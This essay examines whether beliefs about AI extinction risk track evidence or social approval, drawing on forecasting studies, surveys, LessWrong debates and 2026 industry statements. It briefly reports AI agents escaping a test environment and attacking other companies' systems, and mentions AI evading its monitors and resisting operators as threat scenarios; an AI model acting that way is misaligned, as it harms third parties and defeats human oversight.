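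Being right about how capable AI will become also does not make someone right about whether it will kill people. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. People's accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various long-run catastrophes were.

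The experts did better on AI. On average, they had given a 24.6% chance to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate.

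People may adopt views about extinction for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill, such as social approval, which would fit a near-zero correlation. The correlation would fit equally well if predicting the next 75 years takes different skills from predicting benchmark scores.

### When opponents spend two months talking

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes another project by the same institute, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

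Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. Members of each might have feared losing face with their own side, but they also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Two honest groups with such different views of what counts as good evidence could easily read the same material and hardly change their minds.

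The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried group. It would be odd for the sceptics to give such bad outcomes a 30% chance if they were only showing loyalty to a side that dismisses AI risk.

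Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which developments before 2030 would change their minds. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their own peers changed their minds. People may follow their peers for approval, or because they expect sensible peers to have learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely. Researchers could test this by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds, then letting those peers see only some of the participants' answers. People who want approval should follow their peers more closely when they know their peers will see their answers.

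The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Since then, AI agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's computers. Asking the same 11 people again would show whether they meant it.

### How far beliefs should move

There is a mathematical check on whether people change their minds too much. A rational forecaster who expects to be more worried next month should be more worried now. So if p₀ is her probability today and p₁ is her probability after the next piece of news, the average of p₁ over everything she might learn is p₀. It follows that

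E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

where E means the average over possible news. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero when someone is sure. The equation therefore means that the expected squared movement in a belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and the same holds for the total over many steps.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a case that illustrates this. A worried forecaster puts catastrophe at 25% and awaits the answer to some question. There is a 20% chance that the answer will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 29.7%. Her expected squared movement is

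0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047² = 0.0088

Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and averages 0.1787 afterwards, a fall of 0.0088.

Suppose someone's estimate goes from 25% to 40% and back, twice, as the mood among their friends changes. The squared movements add up to 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, yet they end up as uncertain as they began. This could happen once to a rational person who got conflicting news. If it happened on average across many people and many unrelated questions, they would be overreacting to something, possibly the shifting social mood.

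The test has a serious gap, because it cannot detect people who never change their estimates. Someone who stays at 25% whatever happens shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass. If a crony belief makes people stubborn, the test will reveal this only once the question is resolved, which is too late when the question is about extinction.

Most arguments about AI also don't include a series of probabilities that others can check. In a LessWrong comment, Randall quotes Yudkowsky explaining that he avoids naming years because he thinks doing so harms clear thinking, and that he worries any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. This gives outsiders fewer forecasts to score.

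*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that our uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance that no single probability can describe. It compares this to rolling a die when you know only that at least one side has a star and at most four do. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. If CSET is right, a person's p(doom) might move from 20% to 60% because they picked a different point in the same range, without learning anything.

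Liam Robins's *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) reports one of the few precise before-and-after figures, a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. A rational forecaster at 3.38% should give at most a 19% chance (3.38 ÷ 17.42) to ever reaching 17.42%, since otherwise her expected future estimate would be higher than her current one. A rise this large should therefore be fairly unusual, but not shocking. If most people who had been near 3% made the same jump, that would still be weak evidence of faulty reasoning, because they all saw the same year of AI news.

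The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) tracks how the same people's forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 changed over nine months. On a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8, the average forecast rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had, so they had more to correct. This pattern looks like a response to evidence, although the forecasts concern AI's importance and not its danger.

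### The Harvard survey

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event one evening in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk on why AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

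Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies faced little outside interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%. But 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. Among the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. All the groups started with similar estimates. Evidence could produce this pattern, because arguments change people's minds most when they are new. Social pressure could too, because newcomers had the least reason to resist the prevailing view in the room, and Kestin and Soares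 acknowledge that some people may have felt pressed to give higher answers. The decline among experts could easily be chance, since it comes from only two people.

Newcomers knew from the book's title which position the talk would argue for. Their estimates rose by 12 points on average, but if they had expected that rise, they should have raised their estimates before the talk. They may have found the arguments better than expected, but because they all heard the same arguments, their answers are closer to one surprise than to 15 independent ones.

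The speaker helped run the survey, which had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later. A more informative test would randomly assign people to hear Soares or an equally good sceptic, then ask them again a month later, when they were back among their friends. If their opinions had returned to those of their friends without anyone offering new arguments, that would suggest social influence.

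### Concessions after the events of 2026

People who care about evidence should sometimes admit that events count against their views. In 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems, and AI agents attacked computer systems without permission. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call.

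These three lead companies that are racing to build powerful AI, so their statements go against what an accelerationist audience would reward. But the statements might please regulators and the public, and Millar finds Amodei's and Altman's full of contradictions. Amodei was also already worried before he made these statements. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites his earlier estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

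In November, Amodei still rejected a pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His statement would be more useful as a commitment if he said what observation would change his mind. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

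Other concessions were partial. Caplan grants that AI has developed much faster than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will drive humans extinct. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, opposes a pause by individual companies but accepts that AI could kill everyone, for instance by evading the systems that monitor it and using biological weapons. He sees no realistic way for this to happen in the next three years. The company Mechanize sponsored his post, and he promises that this didn't affect his views.

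In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) says that language models are now close to matching the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, so the new view suits his interests better than the old one did. But AI systems also held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting tournament, and those results are sufficient reason for him to change his mind, whatever he stood to gain.

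*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar demand of doomers. It suggests that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. It explains the fear partly in social terms, suggesting that people with an old, unrecognised distress may feel heard when others agree that everything is terrible. One reader replied that most people with short timelines expect the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little.

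The reply's arithmetic is correct. Suppose someone gives doom by 2037 a 20% probability, with only 2 of those 20 percentage points falling before 2028. If doom hasn't happened by 2028, their estimate should drop to 18/98, or about 18%. But a person can keep postponing the date, and a checkpoint agreed in advance would reveal this. The checkpoint would work best with specific observations, such as whether AI systems have become more or less likely to resist their operators, because a situation can feel the same for many reasons.

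### Opinions on separate questions

People who adopt a whole set of opinions to fit in with a group should agree with it even on questions that have little to do with one another. A 2023 LessWrong post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, observes that the camps don't line up neatly. It uses the name "realists" for a group that includes ethicists such as Gebru, critics such as Marcus, and people worried about AI in the hands of foreign enemies. Its account of the three camps comes to roughly this:

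| Question | Doomers | Accelerationists | Realists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might AI match humans at most tasks within a few years? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is extinction a serious worry now? | Yes | No | No |
| Is too little regulation a bigger danger than too much? | Yes | No | Yes |

On every question, two of the three camps agree and the third dissents, and each camp sides with each of the others once. This pattern is hard to explain as simple opposition to a rival. The camps' answers also mostly follow from their beliefs about how soon AI will be powerful and how hard it will be to control. For example, someone who doubts that powerful AI is near has a good reason to worry about other things first.

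Individual people fit into groups even less neatly. Readers of the post pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, worries about both extinction and the concentration of power. The author added that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who argued against the doomers in a public debate, had elsewhere accepted that existential risk was possible but gave it a lower priority.

A stronger test would compare people who agree on the premises. In the earlier example, two opinions correlated at 0.36 because both depended on whether AI would have goals of its own. The correlation disappears among researchers who give the same answer about goals. If opinions still correlated among real researchers who agreed on every relevant premise, social reward or shared sources would be more likely causes. Field's clusters do not settle this, because he reported correlations across his whole sample.

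Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, would be a good subject for such a test. A doomer might oppose releasing them because nobody can take them back, and an ethicist might support it because outsiders can then inspect the models and depend less on large companies. But another ethicist might worry that they make it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people. People in either camp could share the same premises and still disagree about release, so near-unanimity within a camp would need an explanation.

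In Friedrich's experiment, which Häggström describes, concern about extinction increased concern about present harms, whereas some ethicists expect it to crowd out that concern. Forecasters who doubt the worst outcomes can also expect serious harm. The sceptics in the earlier collaboration, most of them superforecasters, put extinction or collapse by 2100 at about 0.1%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%.

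Disasters of that size are still different from the bias and surveillance that ethicists study. A direct test would be to ask the same people how much they worry about extinction and about, say, unfair hiring software, and see whether those who worry more about one worry less about the other.

### Private and public statements

People who express a view only to please others should express it less when nobody can identify them, but anonymity should make no difference to people who believe it. Comparing what people say publicly and anonymously can therefore detect pretence, but not crony beliefs, which are sincere.

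The clearest evidence about doomers is Häggström's account of how calling for a slowdown was nearly taboo before 2022, which suggests that some of them once understated their views. In the passage that Randall quotes, Yudkowsky likewise worries that his feelings about timelines "may be unwise to voice". Neither case shows anyone exaggerating the danger to please friends.

Every participant in the Harvard survey was anonymous both times, so it can't show how people would have answered in front of colleagues. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people at AI conferences to answer with or without their names attached. They would need to do this at safety workshops, ethics conferences and accelerationist gatherings, and ask each group about one opinion it likes and one it dislikes.

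### Dissent and sacrifice

Repeating what one's friends already think is easy, but someone who loses standing by saying something the group dislikes is probably not after its approval. LessWrong displays a score for each post based on readers' votes, and these scores roughly measure what one largely doomer community rewards.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticised a view that had become popular on the site where the essay was posted, that AI companies should stop work at once even if their rivals carry on, and that worried employees should resign. Scott Alexander argued that this could waste a careful company's chance to use its lead for safety research, a plan he said some newer members regard as an accelerationist plot. The post nonetheless scored 515 points.

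Three days later, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company would pause and then resume if nobody followed. The post scored 438 points. A week after that, Grace (2026) complained in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the "sophisticated and worldly position" around her was to worry about over-regulation, when she thought stopping dangerous AI mattered far more. That post scored 398 points.

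Readers thus rewarded people on both sides of the argument, which counts against the idea that they approve of only one policy. It also means an author loses little by dissenting in this way, so such dissent is weak evidence of independence. All three authors accept that AI could be catastrophic, and all were already well known to many readers.

A post that rejects more of the community's outlook did much worse, scoring 10 points. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would probably end in a long slump for AI. Readers may have disliked the conclusion, found the argument poor, or not noticed a less famous author. To find out, a researcher could show readers equally good arguments for and against a pause, with the authors' names removed.

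Sacrifice is harder to fake, so someone who gives up a well-paid job probably means what they say. Millar reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 over the industry's record on safety. But many other AI researchers publicly echoed the researcher's concerns, and according to Williams, people accept losses because doing so proves their commitment to a group. Resigning is therefore good evidence that someone is sincere, but it does little to rule out social reward as the reason for their belief. The same is true of Gebru, who lost her job at Google and became more prominent among AI ethicists.

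A sacrifice would be stronger evidence that a belief is sincere if it also lost the person their friends' respect. A doomer might turn down a job at a safety organisation because the danger now seems small. An accelerationist might give up a profitable investment because the danger seems large, and an ethicist might leave a research institute after concluding that extinction matters more than bias.

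A dash in the table below means that none of the evidence discussed above covers that point, though such evidence may well exist. Doomers often publish probabilities and argue in public forums, so outsiders can check more of what they say.

| Test | Doomers | Accelerationists | AI ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Yudkowsky and Colburn accepted bets on doom; refusals at moderate probabilities show little | — | — |
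| Forecast records | *AI 2027* was slightly too fast | Company leaders, some of them accelerationists, were slightly too optimistic | Marcus, a critic often grouped with them, dismissed a correct forecast about mathematics |
| Updating | A worried group fell from 25% to 20% in 2023, partly for reasons outside the debate | — | — |
| Concessions after 2026 | Some oppose stopping unilaterally but still fear catastrophe | Musk and Altman, who are only partly in this camp, backed a slower pace | — |
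| Bundling | Side with accelerationists on AI's speed and with ethicists on regulation | Side with ethicists in doubting extinction | Side with doomers on regulation |
| Views on open weights | — | — | — |
| Private against public | Some held back calls for a slowdown before 2022 | — | — |
| Dissent | LessWrong readers rewarded disagreement over a pause, but not a case for pressing ahead | — | — |
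| Sacrifice | A researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety | — | Gebru lost her job at Google |
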